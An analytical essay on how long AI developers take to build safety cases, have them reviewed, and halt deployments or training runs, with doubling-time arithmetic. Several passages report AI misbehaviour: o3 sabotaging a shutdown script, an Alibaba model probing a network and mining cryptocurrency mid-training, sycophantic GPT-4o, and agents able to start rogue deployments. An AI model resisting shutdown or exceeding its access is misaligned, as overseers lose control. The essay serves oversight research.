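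Anthropic's August report drew the most serious criticism. It was published on August 14, covered the company's models up to July 15, and raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker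 than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report, so a longer investigation might have reached a different verdict.

METR spent longer on the August section about automated research and saw far more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on November 5, alongside its assessment that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Outsiders can't fully check that work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

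| Report or section | Model and release date | Report | METR's review | Release to review | Did METR find the support adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | Draft August 20, published October 28 | October 28, 2025 | 159 days | Yes, with some doubts |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | February 11 | March 12, 2026 | 35 days | Partly, since several claims were weak |
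| February report, automated research | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | February 24 | Of the April 27 version | At least 81 days | No |
| August report, misalignment | Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | August 14 | October 20, 2026 | 133 days | No |
| August report, automated research | Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | August 14 | November 5, 2026 | 149 days | Agreed that risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a threshold |

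METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating every time, but increasingly for its own reasons. In October 2025, the report and the answers to METR's questions were enough. By the following spring, METR was relying on what had happened since the release. Five reviews are too few to establish a trend, and METR may have become stricter as the models became more capable. But if a report is finished only when an independent reviewer finds its support adequate, the pilot is the only one Anthropic clearly finished, and that took until five months after the release.

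### Which part takes longest

Writing is the shortest part of building a safety case, at least for a company that has done it before. The pilot took three months to reach METR as an official draft, partly because Anthropic was inventing the format. The draft on Opus 4.6 came six days after the model's release, although staff may well have started earlier. Revising it took another six days after METR's draft review and removed two significant objections and six minor ones. The 186 pages that Anthropic published in August came out a month after the last date they covered.

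Gathering evidence with known methods takes weeks or months. METR's standard test of general ability takes one to two weeks, and the pilot's review took 69 days from draft to publication. Developers can't get some evidence until they release the model, such as the weeks of uneventful public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. A limited release would provide some of this evidence at lower risk.

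Checking that safeguards are really in place also takes longer than it sounds. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and after finding it, the company raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, ai.rud.is reports. A safety case written in good faith during those months could have listed the filters as evidence, and a reviewer who read only that document could not have known they were off.

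Missing methods have held back Anthropic's safety cases for longer than writing or testing has. One missing method is a way to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to do this for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later, the lack of such a limit was among METR's main objections to the Opus 4.6 report. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran a quick test of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it needed more hard tasks. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

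METR published its suite of longer tasks on November 20, almost 13 months after its recommendation. That is more than twice as long as the slowest of Anthropic's reports took from release to review.

Part of this delay came from a lack of effort rather than a lack of knowledge. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR still thought it feasible to build tests that would establish an upper limit for the models of the time. It also recommended better surveys, which would take weeks. A company that assigned more people to building tests could probably have closed much of the gap.

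Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, and no one can give a date for solving it. METR raised it in October 2025 and again, more forcefully, in early 2026. Anthropic still listed it among the limitations of its August report and acknowledged that it might be more common than the company believed. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers had no agreed way to measure whether more capable models would try to escape or take control from humans. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

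Which part takes longest therefore depends on what the developer has to prove. Developers already have usable methods for showing that filters stop novices from getting help with a weapon, and they spend the months attacking and repairing the filters. To show that a highly capable model has no hidden dangerous goals, they mostly have to wait for better methods. That wait had already lasted almost a year when METR published its October 2026 verdict.

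### How long outside testers get

Independent testers usually get access to a model only shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The list is a rough guide, because an AI model did the research, miclchen checked only some of the entries, and many developers disclose no testing time.

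| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
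| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days to test for most serious risks. Only GPT-5 came close, with METR first getting access four weeks before the release. Outsiders began testing versions of GPT-4o earlier, about ten weeks before OpenAI released it in May 2024, but no source gives the length of any one tester's access.

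A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones after an odd result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

Reviewing an argument takes longer than running tests. METR needed two weeks to draft its review of the Opus 4.6 report and about ten weeks to complete the pilot, during which Anthropic revised the report. At that pace, a developer that wants its safety case reviewed before release would have to hold back a finished model for between two and ten weeks, even if every method it needed already existed. It could shorten the wait by showing reviewers the argument while the model was still in training.

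Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies, and METR, an outside assessor, wrote the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The main danger was a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR had published the report by June 9, at most about 12 weeks after that period ended. OpenAI had also answered a list of assumptions from METR about GPT-5, and METR later used a similar list for Anthropic's pilot. An outside assessment avoids the problem of a developer arguing its own case, but the assessor still depends on what each company agrees to show it.

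### When the next model arrives first

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. Opus 4.6 came 73 days later, and Opus 4.7 followed 70 days after that. If a model's report and its review are finished more than about ten weeks after the model's release, a newer model is likely to be in use already.

Only the Opus 4.6 sabotage report met that deadline. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the pilot's review, and the next Opus model less than four weeks after METR published that review. Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview by the time METR reviewed the April 27 version of the February risk report, and METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that neither the report nor the review applies to that model. The August report only covered models up to mid-July, and by October Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5.

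A developer can still apply the criticisms in an out-of-date review to its next report. But if it keeps releasing models in the meantime, it is relying on an assessment of a weaker system. It can avoid this by reviewing faster, releasing less often, or reusing an old safety case for the new model.

Anthropic planned from the start to reuse the pilot's conclusion, so the pilot set out a range of future models to which it would also apply. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within that range after Anthropic privately explained how the model differed from Opus 4, which avoided a second full review. However, the check relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much additional effective computing power had gone into its newer models, which METR couldn't directly verify.

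Reuse was harder to justify for Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was unlikely to have very different goals. METR, which had private information about how the two differed, thought the changes were large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It also wanted Anthropic to add a condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since that developer might have weaker safeguards. With that condition, a case could lapse even if the model had not changed.

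Developers can reuse some parts of an earlier safety case. The list of routes to sabotage shrank from nine to eight between the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report and otherwise hardly changed. A developer can also reuse the description of its monitoring if it checks that the monitoring still works as described. Claims about what a model can't do go out of date fastest. The pilot relied on Opus 4 being unreliable beyond tens of minutes of autonomous work. Less than nine months later, Opus 4.6 had a task horizon of about 12 hours, with wide uncertainty. The first figure is for reliable work and the second is for a 50% chance of success, but even so, the new report could not have reused the old claim.

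In the August report, Anthropic made the narrower claim that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so more of the argument has to rest on the models' goals and on safeguards. Buhl, Sett and colleagues had expected developers to need such arguments for more dangerous systems, and warned that nobody yet knew how to make them reliably. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating mainly because of the models' limited abilities. If those limits disappear before better methods arrive, a developer might still lack a credible case, however quickly it wrote its next report.

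### Whether safety cases are worth the time

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expect to solve many of the open problems by writing sketches and templates. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, and a template is a rough argument that others can fill in. Anthropic's second report came much faster than its first, which gives some support to this view. But templates mostly save writing time, which was never the main obstacle. They are more useful for showing a developer which claims it has no way to support, so researchers can start developing the missing methods sooner.

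Safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers in established industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers mostly write theirs at the end of development and argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in testing. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision the company has already made.

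If they are right, a developer has to start its safety case before it trains the model, and if it waits until afterwards, some of the evidence may no longer exist. In the pilot, for example, Anthropic didn't know how much its training had distorted the model's written reasoning until METR asked, months after the release. A company keeping a safety case from the beginning would have recorded this during training. Starting early can't solve the whole problem, because AI developers don't yet know which training choices reliably produce a model with safe goals, in the way that aircraft engineers know which design choices prevent a wing from breaking.

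A more basic doubt is whether writing safety cases improves anyone's judgment. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Cotra similarly thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should produce and publish much more evidence about the risk before they worry about auditing structured cases.

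The staff surveys support this worry. Five people changed their answers in the direction that supported Anthropic's conclusion, and a missing answer became a "no" in the next report. Both are errors to expect when people gather evidence for a conclusion they already hold, though neither shows bad faith. On the other hand, METR could criticise the surveys because Anthropic had stated what it was using them to prove. A written argument also gives reviewers specific assumptions to question, which is how the problem with the pilot's training was found. Buhl, Sett and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners there consider them effective.

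The sensible compromise is for a developer to write the argument early and use it to identify missing evidence while there is still time to collect it. The developer also has to be willing to publish a case that fails, and nobody has yet seen that happen. Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in all the assessments that METR reviewed, and METR agreed each time. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews in March and October 2026. It didn't use that right, but neither review contradicted its overall rating.

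## How long it takes to halt a deployment or a training run

A developer that can't finish its security, safeguards or safety case in time can still halt. Halting can mean ending customers' access to a model, ending its use inside the company, stopping a training run, or stopping work on successor models. A developer can do any one of these without the others. For example, it may stop selling a model but go on using it to write code, and if it stops a training run, it still has the models it has already finished.

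Unlike the other protective measures, a halt usually takes little work. Engineers can cut off customers within hours and stop a training run within minutes. Most of the lead time goes into noticing the danger and deciding it is bad enough to act on. Stopping work on successor models is harder because there is no single thing to switch off.

### Ending customers' access

Customers use a hosted model by sending requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. They never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can end access by refusing their requests or redirecting them to another model. Redirecting them is quickest when an older model is already running on enough machines to take over the traffic.

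On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

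Going by those dates, OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem, less than a day to decide on the rollback, and about a day to carry it out. But some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. If the lead time is counted from the testers' remarks, the rollback was only a small part of it.

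OpenAI also had an acceptable older version to return to, and few people wanted to keep the faulty one. Halting a model is harder when customers like it and have built products on it. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. A developer that withdraws a popular model because of a danger users can't see should expect similar pressure.

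### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government forced a much larger halt on June 12, 2026, by making Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, over the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and that its chief executive raised the matter with the US Treasury secretary on June 11. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

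| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon alerts US officials |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts that it is revoking access in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |
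| June 26 | The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Anthropic announced the withdrawal about three and a half hours after the government's order and completed it less than five hours after the order. The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, lists the suspension notice at 00:50 UTC. The withdrawal had to include customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice telling its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access.

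The government took about a day to decide, while Anthropic never decided to halt on its own. Axios reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, but a source at Anthropic described the 1 p.m. call as a demand that came without details of the threat. On either account, Anthropic received a request before it received an order, and it kept the models running until the order came. It considered the bypass minor, but a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The two sides disagreed about how serious the same finding was, so better technical controls would not have made the decision quicker.

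Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order required a licence only for supplying the models outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A developer that already knew who its users were could have carried out a narrower halt. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut one telecommunications company off from Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly.

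Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone. Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, too dangerous for general release in April, but had given it to roughly 200 organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some of them, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, could still use it a week after the order, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

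### Why the return took longer than the withdrawal

Fable 5 became available again 19 days after the order, so restoring access took nearly a hundred times as long as removing it. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but two days later talks had ended with the controls still in place. On June 26 the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", writing that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, did not return to the public until July.

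By then the US government's AI standards centre had tested Anthropic's new filter. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is not publicly known which of these the government demanded and which Anthropic offered. At least one condition may have been unrelated to the model. On June 12 an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

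Anthropic argued afterwards that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. These steps should shorten the time it takes to notice a serious jailbreak and decide how to respond. For the most severe class, though, Anthropic promises only to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has not said at what score it would withdraw a model.

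A developer can avoid much of this disruption by restricting a model's release before customers depend on it. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, and it had no existing users of the model to cut off.

### Ending use inside the company

Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop the developer's own staff from using it. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign-national employees, but not its American employees, from both models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the June 26 letter exempted the foreign nationals from the Mythos 5 restrictions after two weeks but left those on Fable 5 unchanged. Anthropic did not say in its statements of June 12 or June 30 whether its American employees kept using the models, so the case shows how fast a company can cut off customers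 but not how fast it can stop using a model itself.

To halt a deployment, a developer revokes the credentials that people and programs use to reach the model. This step is simple, but the developer also has to find every place where the model is running. AI agents can work for hours without a person watching, start other programs and pass jobs to copies of themselves. METR concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. Revoking ordinary credentials might not stop agents that have obtained their own. Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered exchanges with contractors suggest that a developer may also lack a complete list of the ordinary routes to its model.

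A model might also interfere with the halt. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model, during a series of maths problems, that a script would soon shut down its computer. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. The model controlled the computer that held the script, so a developer should keep its halting controls on systems that its agents can't change. The result doesn't show that o3 could have stopped OpenAI from cutting off its servers.

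Noticing a problem is probably the slowest part of halting an internal deployment. Customers complained publicly about GPT-4o within days, but nobody outside the company sees what an internal agent does. Deciding to halt can also be slow, because the people who would have to order it may rely on the model for their own work. A developer can make that decision easier by keeping an older, better-understood model ready for its staff.

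### Stopping a training run

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains everything needed to resume the run: the weights, the running averages used to update them, the position in the training data and the current settings. Engineers stop a run by saving a final checkpoint and ending the program on every machine, and they resume it by loading that checkpoint. If a run ends without warning, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint.

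Saving a checkpoint is fast even for a very large model. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights. A common training setup stores about 14 bytes per weight, including the optimizer's running averages, or about 5.7 terabytes in total. Meta's storage system could sustain two terabytes a second, so writing the checkpoint would take about three seconds at full speed.

Restarting is also routine. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones, yet more than 90% of the time went into useful training. The lost time was therefore at most about 130 hours, an average of 17 minutes per interruption. Developers also return to earlier checkpoints when training goes wrong. While Google was training its PaLM model, announced in 2022, the error rate jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump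 and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

The money lost during a pause can matter more than the technical work of halting. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The developer can reduce this loss by using the chips for other work, such as serving customers' requests or running small experiments, although chips set up for one huge run may take time to reassign.

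A developer needs much longer to notice that a training run should stop than to stop it. A half-trained model can't yet follow instructions well, so testers may have to train a copy further before they can see what it can do. If the developer tests a checkpoint every four weeks and each round of tests takes two weeks, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for up to six weeks, about half of a three-month run. Testing more often would shorten the delay. Pausing the run during each test would also shorten it, but would cost much more.

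Even obvious faults can escape notice during training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2019 that a coding error had reversed the reward in one of their experiments, so the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could. The staff were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. More recently, researchers at Alibaba described a model that probed the company's internal network and mined cryptocurrency while they were training it to use software tools. The company's firewall flagged the activity, which the team first treated as an ordinary security problem. They traced it to the model only after it had recurred in several runs.

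No frontier developer has publicly documented stopping a large training run because the model was becoming too dangerous, though some may have done so privately. In the closest cases, developers delayed or withheld finished models. OpenAI spent months on GPT-4's safety before releasing it, and in July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, to do more safety tests. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It is well established that engineers can stop a run within minutes, but without an observed case, it is not established how long a company would take to decide to stop one for safety reasons.

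### Stopping work on successor models

A training run is a program running on a known list of machines, so a developer can tell when it has ended. Work on successor models is broader and includes collecting data, testing ideas on small models, designing the next run, buying chips and retraining existing models. Much of this work also serves other purposes. An experiment may make a model both safer and more capable, and answering customers with less computing power frees chips for research.

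Before halting, a developer has to define which work the halt covers. It might ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, which it can check from the records of its own machines. But researchers could keep finding better methods below the limit, so the first large run after the halt would start from a better position. Banning all work that makes models more capable would prevent this, but someone would have to judge whether each project falls under the ban. Writing and explaining such rules would probably take weeks, though nobody has tried it at a frontier developer.

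Deciding to halt takes longer still. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company was not then training GPT-5. This did not mean OpenAI had halted work on a successor, because a company can spend a long time preparing a model before its main training run begins.

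### What safety frameworks require

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting development if a model reaches the Critical threshold before the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework does not yet specify these, so a model that crossed the threshold today would trigger the clause. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision.

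The clause may still take effect slowly because of the evidence it requires. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A developer that waited for this sign would stop only after months of acceleration. The framework also accepts an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than the best people, but the company would have to recognise that an agent had reached that level.

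Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to judge a safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. The requirement works best before launch, because a model that has already been released keeps running unless someone acts to stop it.

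Anthropic used to have the most explicit clause on halting training. In its October 2024 policy, it promised to compare any model in training with the model that had first required stronger security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause the run until that security was in place. If even interim protections failed, it would replace a deployed model with a weaker one or delete the weights. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions.

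Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, made pausing depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay its work when no competitor is close, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI has a milder provision that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, find that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the other developer.

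None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to order a halt, though governments may have that power by law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In June, the US government used export controls in a letter to Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied the same evening, but a company that went to court instead could make the decision much slower. Both powers deal mainly with access to a model, so a developer could comply with either kind of order and continue training the model's successor.

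### Whether a pause should depend on competitors

The best argument for Anthropic's condition is that a pause delays a dangerous capability only until the nearest competitor reaches it. Suppose a developer is four months ahead. A pause of up to four months delays the capability by the length of the pause. If the developer pauses for a year, the competitor gets there after four months, and the other eight add nothing to the delay. Meanwhile the developer loses income, staff, influence over policy and the chance to study the most capable models. If it was also the more careful of the two, its absence may make the outcome worse.

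But this argument is about when a capability first appears, and many dangers grow with the number of developers that have it. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, independently of each other. The chance of at least one theft is 19%. If one developer never builds a model with the capability, the chance falls to 10%, even if its competitor continues. The same applies to accidents with internal agents, and partly to misuse, since an attacker can choose the service with the weaker safeguards.

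A developer also has trouble knowing whether it has a lead, because its competitors keep their best models private. On June 12 an administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Two weeks later the government was asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Clear evidence of a lead on the first date would have looked much weaker on the second, though the request doesn't prove that the models were equally dangerous. The condition adds another judgment to the slowest part of a halt, and leaves it to a company that earns more if it decides that its competitors are close.

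If every developer agrees to stop only when it has a significant lead, none has to stop when several are close together, even if all of them believe that stopping would be wise. A promise to pause if the others do would serve them better, as long as each could check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's policy favours rules for the whole industry, and its reasoning about competition is a good argument for such rules but a weaker one for continuing until they exist.

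The condition is also more persuasive for a long halt in developing successor models, when a competitor could take the lead, than for withdrawing a model for a few weeks to repair a known fault. Anthropic lost its two best models for most of June and was still among the leading developers that autumn. One case can't show that every company would recover so well, and nothing suggests that Anthropic stopped developing new models during those weeks. Still, its recovery makes it harder to argue that any pause, however short, would leave a developer unable to compete.

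### Halting after the weights have left

All four kinds of halt depend on the developer controlling every copy of the model. If someone has stolen or published the weights, the developer can shut down its own service within hours, but the other copies keep running.

Meta could not recall its first LLaMA models after their weights leaked in 2023. It announced the models on February 24 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them. Those models were too weak to be very dangerous. If a model that could help someone build a biological weapon had leaked as quickly, its developer would have had only about a week to halt the release.

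Shutting down the official service after the weights are stolen can even make things worse. The thief still has a copy without filters or monitoring, while people who used the developer's version to find and fix software flaws lose access. The EU's cybersecurity agency was in a similar position in June, when it lost access to Mythos while some private companies kept theirs. The order would not have affected a hostile state that had the weights. A developer that discovers a theft should consider keeping the model available to trusted defenders, unless the service itself helps the attacker.

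After a model is stolen, other halts may still be worth ordering. The intruder may still be inside the network, waiting to take the next model, so stopping the current training run and moving its checkpoints to isolated storage could keep the thief from getting a better one. Cutting off internal agents would help if one of them had taken part in the theft. The developer would need to act within hours, but RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. If a model's theft would be catastrophic, the developer has to halt before anyone can take the weights, and it is safest to halt before the training run that would produce them.

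## Comparing lead times with capability doublings

A developer that wants its protections ready before a dangerous model exists has to estimate how far AI will advance in the time the work takes. If the best task horizon doubles every D months, it doubles L/D times over a lead time of L months and grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). METR's estimate of D was 7 months originally, 4.3 months in January 2026, and 3.6 months in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

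| Lead time | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.06 doublings, 1.05-fold | 0.05 doublings, 1.04-fold | 0.03 doublings, 1.02-fold |
| Two months | 0.6 doublings, 1.5-fold | 0.5 doublings, 1.4-fold | 0.3 doublings, 1.2-fold |
| Six months | 1.7 doublings, 3.2-fold | 1.4 doublings, 2.6-fold | 0.9 doublings, 1.8-fold |
| One year | 3.3 doublings, 10-fold | 2.8 doublings, 7-fold | 1.7 doublings, 3.3-fold |
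| Five years | 16.7 doublings, 100,000-fold | 14 doublings, 16,000-fold | 8.6 doublings, 380-fold |

A developer needs roughly a week to patch a filter. Anthropic took about two months between holding back Claude Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 with broader filters. METR and Anthropic needed slightly less than six months to finish the first sabotage report, and the SL5 Task Force's target for activating SL5 is six months once the parts that take longest to build are in place. Dean forecasts that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year, and RAND gives five years as an example for defences against the strongest states.

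The choice of doubling time hardly matters for the filter patch, since the horizon grows by 5% at most. Over five years, the horizon grows anywhere from 380-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the doubling time. The larger figure is hard to take literally, because it would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of about 2,000 working years.

### How much warning a developer has

A one-year job that spans 3.3 doublings may still finish in time, depending on how far today's models are from being dangerous. If the dangerous horizon is a thousand times today's, the developer has about ten doublings, or three years at the fast rate, and can finish comfortably. If it is only twice today's, the developer has 3.6 months and will finish more than eight months late.

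Let H0 be today's horizon and H* the horizon at which a model becomes dangerous. After t months the horizon is H0 × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H* and solving for t gives the warning time:

W = D × log2(H*/H0)

A developer that starts now is late if L is greater than W, or equivalently, if the number of doublings in the lead time, L/D, is greater than the number of doublings left, log2(H*/H0).

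This example sets H* at 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person. The number is only illustrative, and nobody has shown that danger begins there. METR's time horizon estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* also reports. Growing from 16 to 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings, which would take about 25 months at 3.6 months each. Starting from 8.5 hours would take about 28 months, and starting from 55 hours about 19.

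The newest published horizon is about one work week, or 40 hours. Growing from there to 2,000 hours is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which reduces the warning time to about 20 months. If each calculation starts from the month of its measurement, the earlier one reaches 2,000 hours in April 2028 and this one in summer 2028. The later date isn't evidence of a slowdown, because METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

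Errors in the estimate of today's horizon have a limited effect on the warning time. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would add about two months of warning. The guess about H* matters far more. At the fast rate, every tenfold change in H* shifts the warning time by a year, so a threshold of 200 hours would leave about eight months and one of 20,000 hours would leave about 32 months.

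We can also turn the formula around to find the horizon at which work has to start, which is H* × 2^(−L/D). With H* at 2,000 hours and today's horizon at 40, the results are:

| Lead time | Start by this horizon (D = 3.6) | Time left before starting | Start by this horizon (D = 7) | Time left before starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,910 hours | 20 months | 1,960 hours | 39 months |
| Two months | 1,360 hours | 18 months | 1,640 hours | 37 months |
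| Six months | 630 hours | 14 months | 1,100 hours | 33 months |
| One year | 200 hours | 8 months | 610 hours | 27 months |
| Five years | About 1 minute | 40 months too late | 5.3 hours | 21 months too late |

The one-minute figure is an arithmetic result and doesn't correspond to a past date, because time horizons grew more slowly in earlier years. The shortfall is more useful. Even at the slow rate, a developer that begins a five-year security programme today will finish almost two years after models reach a 2,000-hour horizon. A developer whose upgrade takes one year can wait several months before starting, if the threshold really is that high.

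### The argument that developers will be late

People who cite the doubling time as a reason for alarm about slow protections usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Models become dangerous at some task horizon H*.
2. The horizon goes on growing at about its present rate.
3. The developer starts work on a protection only when a model reaches H*.
4. The developer cannot shorten the lead time L.
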